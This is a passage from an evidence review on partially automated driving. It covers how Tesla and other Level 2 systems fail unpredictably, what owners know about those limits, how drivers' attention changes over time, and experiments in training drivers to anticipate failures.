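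In the highway test, the car drove a 5.2-mile stretch ten times on Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, and the driver touched the wheel only when prompted. For the lane-shift test, the researchers painted a construction-style diversion on a track and blocked the old lane with seven traffic cones. In the lane-departure test, Autopilot was off, and the driver nudged the car towards the edge of the road to see whether emergency steering would intervene. In the curve test, the lane markings ended just before two very sharp bends, and the driver ignored every alert.

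| Result | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: intervals between alerts that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Lane shift: runs that avoided all the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lane shift: runs with an alert | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lane departure: runs with neither alert nor steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curve: runs that ended in a safe stop | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
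| Curve: distance into the bends at the first alert, in feet | 628 to 1,253 | 43 to 1,255 | 610 to 1,246 |

Car 2 failed to follow the diversion at the cones every time, so its owner could have learned to expect this after a few attempts. But anyone who had learned from Car 1 or Car 3 would have wrongly expected Car 2 to follow it. On the highway, Car 2 bounced from one side of the lane to the other and repeatedly hit the rumble strips.

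The alerts were much less regular than the steering. In the curve test, all runs began in the same place and at the same speed, yet Car 2 gave its first alert within about 170 feet of entering the bends in five runs and after about 1,250 feet in the other five. At 35 mph, 1,250 feet takes about 24 seconds. Tesla's documentation had led the researchers to expect an alert within 400 milliseconds of the markings disappearing. A driver relying on the alerts could not have predicted when one would come or, at the cones, whether one would come at all.

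The cars looked alike but ran different software versions, and the report's text and appendix are inconsistent about which car had which. Car 2 also had all-wheel drive and a newer computer, the "full self-driving" chip, which should have made it the most capable of the three. It had received an update the evening before its tests began. Its owner said earlier versions had also behaved oddly in the first hour or two after fast charging. With one car of each configuration, Bauchwitz and Cummings could not separate the effects of software, hardware and the individual car.

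The cause may not matter much to the driver. Someone who borrows or rents a Model 3 has no easy way to know that it will behave differently from the last one they drove. Differences between a maker's models can be subtler. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) compared three Tesla models on the same following-distance setting and found that they generally kept different gaps at a given speed. A driver used to the gap in one could misjudge the gap in another.

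These results are from 2020 and are little evidence of how well today's Teslas drive. The study still matters because few testers examine more than one car of a model, and testing a single car can't reveal differences between cars of the same model.

### Failures in places that look easy

All three Teslas managed the sharp, unmarked bends, which would worry most human drivers, but did worse at detecting a gentle drift off a straight road. Bauchwitz and Cummings concluded that the driving situations that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for an automated system. They suggested that the cameras may pick out a sharp bend more easily than a road edge that approaches gradually, or that Tesla's engineers may have spent more effort on the problems that seemed difficult.

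Tests at the University of Michigan show this mismatch more clearly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware in 14 kinds of simulated traffic situation, running every case three times because the software doesn't always respond the same way. Autoware passed six of the 14. It crashed 2.6% of the time when turning left across oncoming traffic, which learner drivers often dread, but 56% of the time when another vehicle turned left in front of it. It never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but its collision rate was 79% when pedestrians crossed elsewhere.

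Autoware is a research system that crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as a human driver in a separate simulation of city traffic, so its results don't measure how cars on sale perform. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 passed both of the situations that Liu and colleagues tested on a real track. Autoware is also a chain of separate programs, so strange patterns of failure are not limited to end-to-end networks. Its results do show that a weakness can be both surprising and regular. The software handles pedestrians well only on marked crossings, which a driver would be unlikely to guess from using it but could easily be told.

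Trained networks can produce such patterns because they may rely on features nobody intended them to use. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that a network trained on people in orange safety shirts might learn to recognize the shirts instead of the people. Google researchers found a real case, a network that could identify dumbbells only when an arm was in the picture.

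In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cummings describes the crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected readings from the car's laser sensor that had located the bus correctly. A human supervisor would hardly expect the car to miss a bus in plain view.

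Cummings adds that the time of day can change how a car handles a given road, possibly because of the sun's angle. Her Tesla tests only weakly support this. In the curve test, alerts tended to come earlier in brighter conditions, but the result fell just short of statistical significance and came almost entirely from Car 2. If the sun does matter, it is one of the hidden causes that make failures look random to a driver.

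### What an update can change

Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone is probably the best-known example of an update that may have left drivers with wrong expectations. Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) complained of phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for no apparent reason. The study associates this with the loss of radar, and notes that some drivers stopped using the automation for a while. The association rests on users' reports, and other makers' cars have phantom braking too, so it doesn't prove that the change caused the problem. But a driver who knew the earlier system well would have had no reason to expect hard braking on a clear road.

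Updates also remove failure modes. During the Michigan simulations, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Liu and colleagues told its developers, who fixed the fault. A driver who had learned to take over at those roundabouts would then have done so unnecessarily, which is a much smaller problem than a new failure at a place where the driver trusts the software.

A failure mode can appear when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Cummings gives the example of a fleet that moves to a city with a different kind of bus. A driver who takes a car on holiday also changes its surroundings, on a smaller scale.

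### What the driver could have seen

Whether a driver can be taught to foresee a failure depends largely on whether anything visible comes before it. A 2025 taxonomy of Level 2 limitations classifies them partly on this basis. It first sorts limitations into eight types by their source (the environment or other road users), the function they affect (perception and planning, or vehicle control), and whether the obstruction lies outside the system or in its own processing. Dense fog that hides a crossing gate is an example of one type, and an icy road that makes the brakes ineffective is an example of another.

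The taxonomy then records what a driver might notice. A precursor cue, such as fog, darkness or a broken lane line, appears before the limitation takes effect. A limitation cue, such as irregular steering or the absence of expected braking, appears once it has taken effect. Only a precursor cue lets the driver anticipate the limitation, while a limitation cue leaves the driver to notice and act in whatever time remains.

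The researchers tried the scheme on 36 Tesla crashes and 20 incidents reported to the US road safety regulator. Two of the incidents, in which cars suddenly left their lane on quiet highways, did not fit the scheme because the reports included no possible trigger outside the car. Phantom braking is hard to classify for the same reason. The sample was small, and a single researcher sorted the cases with the help of AI tools.

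The distinction is useful for deciding what to teach. The table applies it to failures from the tests and reports above.

| Failure | What the driver can see beforehand | Can it be taught? |
|---|---|---|
| Late response to a cut-in | A vehicle in the next lane drifting over, or a gap that invites one | Yes, but the warning may be very short |
| Wandering in the lane | Worn markings, merging lanes | Yes |
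| No braking for a vehicle parked half in the lane | The vehicle, often from far away | Yes, as "assume it won't brake" |
| Missing a painted diversion | Cones and fresh lines | Yes, though some cars will cope |
| Phantom braking | Usually nothing | Only that it happens |
| Sudden departure from a clear lane | Nothing reported | No |
| Late or missing alert | Nothing | Only not to wait for one |

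Drivers can learn to anticipate failures in rain because they can see when it is raining. In tests from 2021, AAA found that cars in rain and other bad conditions hit a stopped vehicle 17% to 33% of the time and strayed outside the lane markings 69% of the time.

A visible cue is less useful than it seems if it usually appears without a failure. The taxonomy's cues come from crash reports, which leave out the times when cars handled fog or faded lane markings without trouble. A driver told to take over at every worn lane marking would drive by hand for much of a trip in an old city. To learn which cues deserve attention, researchers would have to count how often each one appears with and without a failure.

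Drivers can still prepare for failures they can't learn to predict. They can keep their hands on the wheel in case the car suddenly leaves its lane, and those who know about phantom braking can keep a foot near the accelerator when another car is close behind.

### Machines that predict the failures

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether a second computer could anticipate failures of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot that drivers might miss. They trained a neural network to steer from video, using 420 hours of Autopilot driving by 16 Teslas, and compared its steering with Autopilot's. They needed no access to Tesla's software. They treated strong disagreement between the two systems as a sign that the situation was difficult.

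To measure disagreement, they divided each system's steering angle by 10 degrees, capped the result at 1 in either direction, and added up the differences between the two systems over one second of video (30 frames). The best threshold for a warning was a total of 10. That averages one third per frame, equivalent to the two systems steering about 3.3 degrees apart for the full second.

To see whether this predicted trouble, Fridman and colleagues used 6,500 disengagements, the moments when the driver took over or Autopilot gave up control. They counted the five seconds before each disengagement and the second after it as the danger period, and drew one-second samples evenly from danger periods and ordinary driving. The mean of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 9.6%, which gives their headline accuracy of 90.4%. The abstract describes this figure as the share of challenging disengagements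 that the system predicted, but it also depends on the false alarm rate.

The result is much less impressive on the road, where ordinary driving is far more common than danger. The 6,500 danger periods last six seconds each, or about 10.8 hours in total, which is 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the miss rate and the false alarm rate were both 9.6%, then in an average hour of driving the system would correctly flag about 84 seconds of danger and wrongly flag about 337 seconds of ordinary driving. Only one flagged second in five would be near a disengagement. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the danger.

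The warning time is also uncertain. A driver could get at most five seconds, and the samples include the second after the disengagement, when a warning would be too late. Fridman and colleagues put a working version in a Tesla, with a screen that displayed disagreements within 200 milliseconds. They say it seemed to help in several difficult moments during an evening rush hour, but this was a demonstration, and they did not measure whether it made the driver safer.

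Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failures. The researchers treated all 6,500 as situations that a person handled better, but drivers also take over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the motorway. When the system appeared to predict a failure, it may therefore sometimes have predicted only that the driver was about to exit.

A deeper difficulty is that two networks can make the same mistake. In a separate experiment, Fridman and colleagues compared two well-known image classifiers. A human, whom they assumed to be always right, checked every picture on which the two disagreed. This caught about 58% of the first classifier's errors. In the other 42%, both classifiers had given the same wrong answer. The risk may be greater in the driving experiment, because the second network learned to steer from Autopilot's driving and could have learned its mistakes too.

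This version also compares only steering. In a cut-out, both systems may steer straight down the lane, so the driver would get no warning that the car was not going to brake.

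## What owners know and how they behave on the road

People who own a partially automated car for years have many chances to see it go wrong. But in surveys, owners know barely more about these failures than people who have never used such a system, which suggests that ordinary use does little to teach drivers to anticipate them. Recordings of owners on the road are more encouraging, because the drivers usually took over in good time, but the recordings are weak evidence about rare failures.

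### What owners know about the limits

Much of the survey evidence concerns adaptive cruise control, one half of a partially automated system. *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving* (Metz, Wörle and Neukum, 2024) cites a 2018 survey by McDonald, Carney and McGehee in which only about half of adaptive cruise control users correctly answered questions about its basic functions and purpose.

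DeGuzman (2023) asked more detailed questions in a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. After removing unreliable responses, DeGuzman had a sample of 102 American and Canadian owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, and 262 people who had never used either. They judged 51 statements about cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. DeGuzman marked the owners' answers against their own car's manual, adding common limitations that some manuals left out.

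Owners answered 51% of the cruise control items correctly, and non-owners 45%. Most of that advantage came from questions about what the system is for and how to operate it. Owners and non-owners scored about the same, 47% and 46%, on the items about limitations that apply to every car.

Only 40% of owners knew that their cruise control might have difficulty with a stationary vehicle ahead, the hazard that a cut-out reveals, and nearly half believed it would have no difficulty. Only 24% knew that the system can't brake with the car's full force. Participants got 39% to 45% of items wrong when a mistake meant overestimating the system, but less than 25% when it meant underestimating it. They were fairly sure of their wrong answers, with an average confidence between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7.

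A wrong answer in the survey may accurately describe what an owner has seen. When asked whether cruise control might have difficulty if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, 63% of owners answered incorrectly, compared with 40% of non-owners. But no car in AAA's track tests hit a vehicle that braked hard. An owner whose car has always handled sudden braking has good reason to answer that it can, despite the warning in the manual that it might not.

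Owners may have become more aware that cruise control can fail to detect stopped vehicles. DeGuzman cites a 2006 survey in which 1% of owners knew that their cruise control would not detect a stopped vehicle, and a 2008 survey in which 22% expected it to work poorly or not at all in that situation. The questions differed, so the trend is uncertain. If awareness did improve, driving probably wasn't the main reason, because non-owners now know about as much as owners.

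### Knowledge and optimism

A percentage score combines how well drivers can tell what the system can do from what it can't with how readily they assume it can do things in general. A driver who answers "yes, it can" to every question will get every real ability right and every limitation wrong. DeGuzman measured the two separately using signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception.

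The first measure, sensitivity, is the chance that a driver rates a randomly chosen real ability as more likely than a randomly chosen imaginary one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The second measure, bias, depends on the share of real abilities that the driver accepts (H) and the share of imaginary ones (F):

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A negative c means the driver leans towards answering "yes, it can".

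| Group | Sensitivity | Bias (c) | Real abilities accepted | Imaginary abilities accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, owners | 0.62 | −0.10 | 62% | 45% |
| Cruise control, non-owners | 0.59 | 0.10 | 52% | 40% |
| Lane keeping, owners | 0.64 | −0.27 | 70% | 51% |
| Lane keeping, non-owners | 0.64 | −0.05 | 62% | 42% |

The last two columns are rough illustrations, calculated from the group averages by assuming that drivers' certainty follows a bell curve. Owners did not differ significantly from non-owners in sensitivity for either system, but they were significantly more inclined to say that the system could do things. Because the survey compared different people at one point in time, it can't show whether using the systems made owners more optimistic or whether optimistic people were more likely to buy them.

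Some owners may have learned from experimenting. Those who said they had learned by trial and error had about three times the odds of scoring in the upper half on cruise control, although the estimate is imprecise (1.2 to 8 times). Having read the manual made no significant difference. According to earlier research that DeGuzman cites, drivers also tend to forget limitations they have read about but never encountered.

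Owners may not notice enough failures to learn much. In a 2016 survey of Autopilot users by Dikmen and Burns, 62% had experienced at least one unexpected behaviour, but 14% had experienced two or more. The 14% figure is surprisingly low, given that AAA's testers recorded an event every few miles. Perhaps owners stop thinking of routine failures as unexpected, in which case the low figure would partly reflect learning.

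### Does knowledge change how drivers use the system?

DeGuzman's participants also rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale. Among people who had never used the systems, those who knew more about them trusted them less. A 0.1 increase in sensitivity was associated with a drop in trust of about 0.16 points for cruise control and 0.14 for lane keeping. Among owners, the drops were 0.09 and 0.04, and neither was statistically significant.

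In a follow-up survey, 43 owners and 150 non-owners rated how likely they would be to do other things at the wheel, such as eating or making phone calls. Both groups said they would do these things more with cruise control and lane keeping on than with neither. People who trusted the systems more also said they would do them more, though among owners this link fell just short of statistical significance. After DeGuzman accounted for trust, knowledge of the systems did not help predict the ratings in either group.

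DeGuzman concluded that teaching drivers every limitation may be the wrong goal, and went on to test responsibility-focused training. The survey only weakly supports that conclusion. For owners of cruise control, the 95% interval for the effect of knowledge on trust runs from a fall of 0.21 points to a rise of 0.03, which includes the fall that DeGuzman found among non-owners. Knowledge might therefore affect owners' trust just as much. The results on owners' intended use come from what 43 people said they would do, and people may behave differently on the road.

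Knowing one fact can also change how a driver acts in one situation without affecting the driver's general trust. DeGuzman cites a 2015 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. A total score on 51 items could easily fail to show an effect like this.

### Ideas that drivers bring with them

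Drivers fall back on assumptions when they have no relevant experience. For *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (2025), Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues interviewed nine Iowa commuters who had driven a Tesla Model S for a working week, using Autopilot only on a divided highway. The interviewers asked what the car would do in various situations, most of which the commuters had not encountered.

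Eight of the nine commuters knew not to use the system on icy roads. Only two knew that it would not react to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four thought it would deal with all three, one thought it would deal with roundabouts and red lights but not intersections, and two didn't know. The commuters were probably better prepared than most new users, since they had two training sessions and already owned cars with adaptive cruise control. Nine people are too few to estimate how common these beliefs are. Tesla's newer software drives on city streets, so the right answers have changed since then, and drivers now have to know which system their car has.

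People also confuse systems that need supervision with systems that don't. Metz and colleagues gave 211 members of a German test-driver panel a description of conditional automation (Level 3) and asked whether four example systems fitted it. Only 42% answered correctly for a motorway system that was Level 2, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Over 90% expected conditional automation to give early warnings. That is reasonable at Level 3, but a driver who expects the same of a Level 2 car may wait for a warning that doesn't come.

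In *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, Novakazi (2025) combined four studies to find where such beliefs come from. One surveyed about 2,000 drivers online in Germany, Spain, the United States and China. Another recorded 132 cars for seven months and followed up with 12 interviews. In the other two, 20 newcomers in the San Francisco area and 16 in Gothenburg drove on public roads in cars where a hidden person could simulate the automation.

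Drivers in these studies understood a system in terms of when they could use it, what the car would do, and what they had to do themselves. Novakazi found that this understanding depended partly on what drivers noticed during the drive, such as the car's braking or its displays. It also depended on their preconceptions, their experience with other systems, how safe the system seemed, and their trust, which could include trust in the brand. One participant looked forward to using a system in the city after reading that it worked well there, although the system was a prototype built only for the study.

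A car's driving style can encourage drivers to believe the car has abilities they have not tested. When the car slowed smoothly to let another vehicle merge, one participant took this as a sign that it had detected both the merging vehicle and the one behind. But poor responses to vehicles cutting in were the most common failure in AAA's Los Angeles tests.

The Gothenburg study, *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), shows how firmly drivers can hold on to their expectations. The researchers explained the car's Level 2 and simulated Level 3 systems to all 16 drivers beforehand, both in writing and in the car, but the drivers still made 64 errors during drives of about 45 minutes. In 37 of these they did something inappropriate, such as trying to switch on the Level 3 system where it was unavailable. In another 25 they were confused about which system was on or what it did,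 and in the remaining two they failed to respond properly to a takeover request.

Novakazi and colleagues attributed 28 of the errors to misunderstandings of what the system was for, 13 to habits from other cars, 12 to expectations from sources such as the media, and 11 to trusting the system in unsuitable situations. They had also designed a clearer display to prevent such errors, but drivers made 33 errors with it and 31 with the older one.

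Five people made all 37 inappropriate actions, so the total overstates how widespread the problem was. Some confusion also made drivers more cautious than necessary, as when they kept watching the road although the Level 3 system allowed them to look away. Because a hidden person did the Level 3 driving, the study is better evidence of how beliefs persist despite instruction than of how well drivers predict real software.

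### Drivers who took over in time

The strongest evidence that drivers learn to anticipate the software's failures comes from Tesla owners who let researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) record their driving. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, and annotators found challenging or "tricky" situations in 8,729 of them. Several annotators discussed each tricky situation until they agreed, and they decided that the driver had responded in time in every one.

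Fridman and colleagues call this "functional vigilance". It includes noticing danger, choosing when and where to hand over to the automation, and deciding when to take back control. A driver who relaxes on an empty stretch and takes over before a difficult merge is vigilant in this sense.

In *MIT Study*, on the technology site Slashdot, a reader named Rei summarizes how drivers responded to tricky situations. In 90.6% of them, the driver anticipated the problem and acted before it developed. In 4.5%, the driver reacted quickly once it had developed, and the other 4.9% fitted neither description. None of the responses were slow or missing. If the drivers had only been reacting to Autopilot's mistakes, the share of quick reactions should have been much larger.

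They also had plenty of opportunity to learn. The cars covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. A tricky situation came up on average once every 13 miles on Autopilot, so a regular commuter could meet several a week.

The journalist Edward Niedermeyer raised several objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, while disclosing that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter. The researchers had recruited owners through flyers, word of mouth and online forums, including some where people were intensely enthusiastic about Tesla. Such owners might drive more carefully than usual when they knew cameras were recording them. Niedermeyer also expected vigilance to decline as Autopilot improved and drivers got used to it. Fridman and colleagues had acknowledged that Autopilot's imperfections might have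 helped keep drivers alert.

The choice of events is a more serious weakness. Fridman and colleagues started from disengagements, so they would not have counted a hazard that the driver missed if Autopilot handled it and stayed on. A driver could therefore have missed many hazards and still received a perfect score. To measure how often drivers miss hazards, a study would also have to sample the road ahead at times when nobody took over.

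The result also doesn't show that drivers could tell which situations Autopilot would get wrong. Someone who takes over before every merge will be in time for the merges Autopilot would have mishandled, but will also take over for those it would have managed. This caution is still useful for safety. In signal detection terms, the study measured hits but not false alarms.

The study also cannot rule out occasional lapses. It recorded no misses in 8,729 situations, but by the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 2,900. Given how often these situations arose in the study, that would be one miss for every 37,500 miles on Autopilot, or nearly 27,000 in a billion miles.

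### How attention changed over a month

Field studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT are less reassuring. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that drivers must use with at least one hand on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of highway driving and noted when drivers were using a phone, eating, grooming or handling other objects, and when they had both hands off the wheel.

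Two software updates arrived during the project and divided the drivers into three groups. In the first two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in weeks three and four than in weeks one and two. The third group did these things often from the beginning. In weeks three and four, drivers were more likely to do them with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually.

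Drivers in the third group spent 22.6% of their recorded highway time on distracting manual tasks, with or without automation, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% in the other groups. Several things could explain this. By the time the third group took part, the steering cut out less often at the system's limits. The researchers had also stressed the benefits of the automation when they introduced it to this group, whereas they had told the earlier groups more about its limitations. The groups also differed in how much they drove and used the automation. Each group had only nine or ten drivers, too few to separate these possible causes.

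Autopilot users also became distracted more often, but they learned something as well. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car monitored attention by sensing whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver didn't, it displayed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

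The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in a little more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles, according to the institute's summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. About half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough, so a reminder did not always mean the driver was inattentive. Most drivers responded quickly, but 16 sequences of reminders ended in a lockout.

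Over the month, the drivers looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities and triggered more first reminders. They also responded faster, so fewer reminders escalated. Mueller and colleagues concluded that people had learned the timing of the reminder sequence and used the gaps for things they were not supposed to do.

This is good evidence that drivers can learn to predict a car's behaviour within weeks when, like the reminders, it is frequent, follows a fairly regular sequence and gives immediate feedback. Most driving failures that matter have none of these properties.

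The MIT project behind the result on functional vigilance also produced evidence of falling attention. *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study* (Loveday, 2021) describes a later study of 290 disengagements by drivers, which found that drivers looked away from the road more when Autopilot was on. Electrek reports that the data came from the same MIT project, which Fridman had previously led.

These findings are compatible. A driver can look away on an easy stretch, look back before a merge and take over in good time. This works when failures occur where the driver expects them, but not in a cut-out on a quiet motorway, because the driver has no cue to look back. Field studies with 14 or 29 drivers can show that attention declined, but they are too small to show how often drivers would miss such a failure.

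### Why owners say they take over

In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving said they took over when they expected the system to fail or saw it do something they didn't want. They also took over in places they considered unsuitable for automation, including curves, hills, slip roads and points where lanes merge or split.

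The owners could anticipate failures without needing to know how the software worked. They had sorted the road into places where they trusted the software and places where they didn't, and part of their list matches what testers found. For example, merging lanes were also among the places where AAA's test cars wandered.

The accuracy of the owners' lists is harder to judge, because someone who takes over on every hill never sees whether the car would have handled them correctly. Owners can also describe only the failures they expected or noticed, so interviews are likely to miss harmless mistakes the car made while the driver was looking elsewhere.

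## Experiments in training drivers

Owners learn little about the software's limits from ordinary driving, so researchers have tried teaching them through written descriptions, videos, classroom lessons and practice in real cars. Most of this training improved drivers' scores on knowledge tests. It changed what they did at the wheel much less, except when the car signalled that it was time to decide or act.

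### Describing the limits

Limitation-focused training lists the situations in which a system may fail. In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested a simple version on 28 people in a driving simulator. One group read a description, similar to an owner's manual, of what a partially automated car could and couldn't do, and the other group got no information. Everyone then watched videos of the car driving through a city and pressed a button whenever they would take over because they thought the car could no longer handle the situation.

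The informed group had read the same description that the researchers used to decide which videos required a takeover, but reading it didn't seem to help them decide correctly. Boelhouwer and colleagues concluded that manuals may not be enough and that drivers may need support in the car that suits the situation they are in.

An experiment with 28 people could easily miss a modest benefit. But the result is plausible, because a driver has to remember the limit and also recognize, while the car is approaching a junction, that the limit applies there.

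### Higher scores, similar decisions

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) describes two larger experiments, run for AAA's research foundation, that each trained 60 people and measured what they learned and what they then did. The training covered adaptive cruise control, partial automation, and a lane-keeping system that nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line. All three were modelled on those in a 2023 Hyundai Elantra.

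Drivers took the same knowledge test before and after the training. They then drove in a simulator, where they had to switch the system off when they thought it had reached its limits.

The first experiment compared three kinds of training, each given to twenty drivers. The first group watched a video about how to operate the systems and where they might fail, such as in fog, in poor light or on sharp curves. The second group watched a longer version that also warned them about trusting the systems too much, losing track of the traffic and using a phone. The third group watched the basic video and had an experimenter explain their mistakes on their first test.

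| Training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic video | 71% | 82% |
| Basic video and driver issues | 73% | 84% |
| Basic video and feedback | 68% | 88% |

Feedback produced the largest gain. The type of training accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much drivers improved (η² = 0.07). But the second test repeated the questions from the first, and the feedback group had already seen the answers, so some of its advantage may come from remembering those questions.

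In the simulator, the groups made the correct decision between 68% and 72% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The type of training accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in reaction times. Few drivers in any group showed much foresight. Drivers correctly switched a system off 255 times, but only 34 of those (13%) came before the difficult stretch began. The rest came an average of about ten seconds after it began.

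The situation affected drivers' decisions far more than the training did. Nearly all drivers (98%) switched off cruise control in heavy traffic, but only 48% switched off lane keeping when the lane lines faded, and 43% switched off cruise control in a dark tunnel. Drivers also underestimated the partial automation, and 42% made the wrong decision on a motorway curve that it could handle.

One result did favour the warnings about driver issues. Drivers who had seen them kept a steadier lane position than the feedback group, by about 3.5 inches on the usual measure of weaving. Zhang and colleagues think the warnings may have made drivers more cautious. However, for two of the three systems they measured weaving after the driver had switched the system off, so the result reflects careful steering more than anticipation of failures.

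These results are weaker evidence against training than they may seem. Every driver received some training, so the experiment can't show how much worse untrained drivers would have done. It could also have missed a useful difference between the groups. Each group made 160 decisions, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about ten percentage points even if every decision were independent.

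A more basic difficulty is that the systems never failed, even in the tunnel and on the faded lines, where the researchers marked drivers wrong for leaving them on. A few drivers said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw nothing go wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether drivers would follow the manual when the car seemed to be working. Zhang and colleagues point out that real drivers may be tempted to do the same, because a system will often appear to work outside its operational design domain.

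### Lessons in a real car

The second experiment compared four ways of teaching 60 drivers. Half learned from a video and half in an Elantra on a one-mile test track. In each half, some drivers only watched, while others answered questions during the video or drove the car. The track included a sharp curve and a work zone where barrels hid the lane lines. All four groups learned about the systems' limits and the driver's role.

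| Training | Average score before | Average score after | Correct decisions in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Video with questions | 76% | 89% | 70% |
| Real car, as a passenger | 79% | 93% | 67% |
| Real car, driving | 74% | 89% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues found that lessons in the car improved knowledge more than video did. The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation, and appeared only after they adjusted for differences such as how much the drivers already knew. Without that adjustment, all four groups gained about 14 points. The passengers finished with the highest test scores but made the fewest correct decisions, though the differences in decisions could be due to chance.

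The researchers suggested that training in the car might help most in situations like those on the track. Their counts only partly support this. On a sharp curve with partial automation, 29 of 30 drivers trained in the car decided correctly, compared with 23 of 30 trained by video. But on a sharp curve with cruise control the numbers were 18 and 19, and in a construction zone they were 18 and 17. None of these differences was statistically significant.

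There were 28 collisions in the 540 simulated drives. Twelve happened on the sharp curve with cruise control, even though the training had covered sharp curves. The drivers apparently either didn't anticipate the curve or expected the car to slow down for it.

Another eight crashes happened in heavy traffic, the only situation in which a system really failed. The cruise control did not keep its distance from the car ahead. Of the 60 drivers, 54 made the correct decision there, so at least two of those who crashed had decided correctly. Some drivers had switched the system off too late to brake.

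Drivers did worst when a vehicle ahead covered the lane line. Only 10 of the 60 responded correctly, compared with 49 when the lines had faded. Both situations are problems because the camera can't see the line. Drivers may have learned "faded lines" as an item on a list without learning the reason, or they may not have noticed that the line was hidden. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to spot subtle changes like this one.

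### Teaching responsibility instead of limits

DeGuzman, whose survey had found little connection between owners' knowledge and their trust, developed responsibility-focused training as an alternative to teaching drivers a list of the software's limits. It stresses the driver's duty to watch the road and intervene. One reason to prefer it is that there are too many limits for drivers to learn and remember.

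DeGuzman first compared the two approaches online. Participants judged dashcam clips before and after watching one of two training videos. Some clips showed situations that called for a takeover. As in the survey, DeGuzman measured separately how well people distinguished these situations from others and how ready they were in general to rely on the car.

The two approaches produced similar results on most measures, and the significant differences pointed to drawbacks of teaching limits. Interviews also suggested that a list of limits could make people who had never used these systems less interested in trying them.

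Stressing the driver's role may put people off too. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, drivers who had seen the extra warnings about driver issues were less satisfied with the systems than those who had seen only the basic video (0.18 compared with 0.59, on a scale from −2 to 2). But the drivers who saw those warnings were also given a list of limits, so the experiment did not directly test DeGuzman's approach.

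DeGuzman then ran an experiment in a driving simulator, where participants could do another task while the automation was on. An attention monitor reminded them to keep their eyes on the road. One group had no training, one learned about the automation's limits and one learned about the driver's responsibility. Drivers with the responsibility training took fewer long glances at the other task and took over sooner when a potential conflict arose. Training in the automation's limits produced neither improvement.

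This is better evidence for training than the AAA experiments, because it includes an untrained group. All the drivers had an attention monitor, so it also suggests that training can help beyond what a monitor does.

Specific examples may still be useful. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) presents the same comparison and reports added benefits for events that the training had covered. A general sense of responsibility alone should have helped equally with every event, so a driver may need both the general message and a few memorable cases of what can go wrong.

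### Knowing, looking and acting

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, which reports the test-track study with the cut-out, helps explain why better knowledge so often fails to change behaviour. In the study's three experiments, a total of 106 drivers received different amounts of instruction.

| Drivers | Instruction beforehand | Reminders during the drive | Response to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
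| 30 | A few general sentences about supervising the car | None | 6 steered; the car braked by itself for everyone |
| 16 | A two-page manual on limits and responsibility | To watch the road | 5 crashed |
| 60 | Half an hour of training, with videos | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | 16 crashed |

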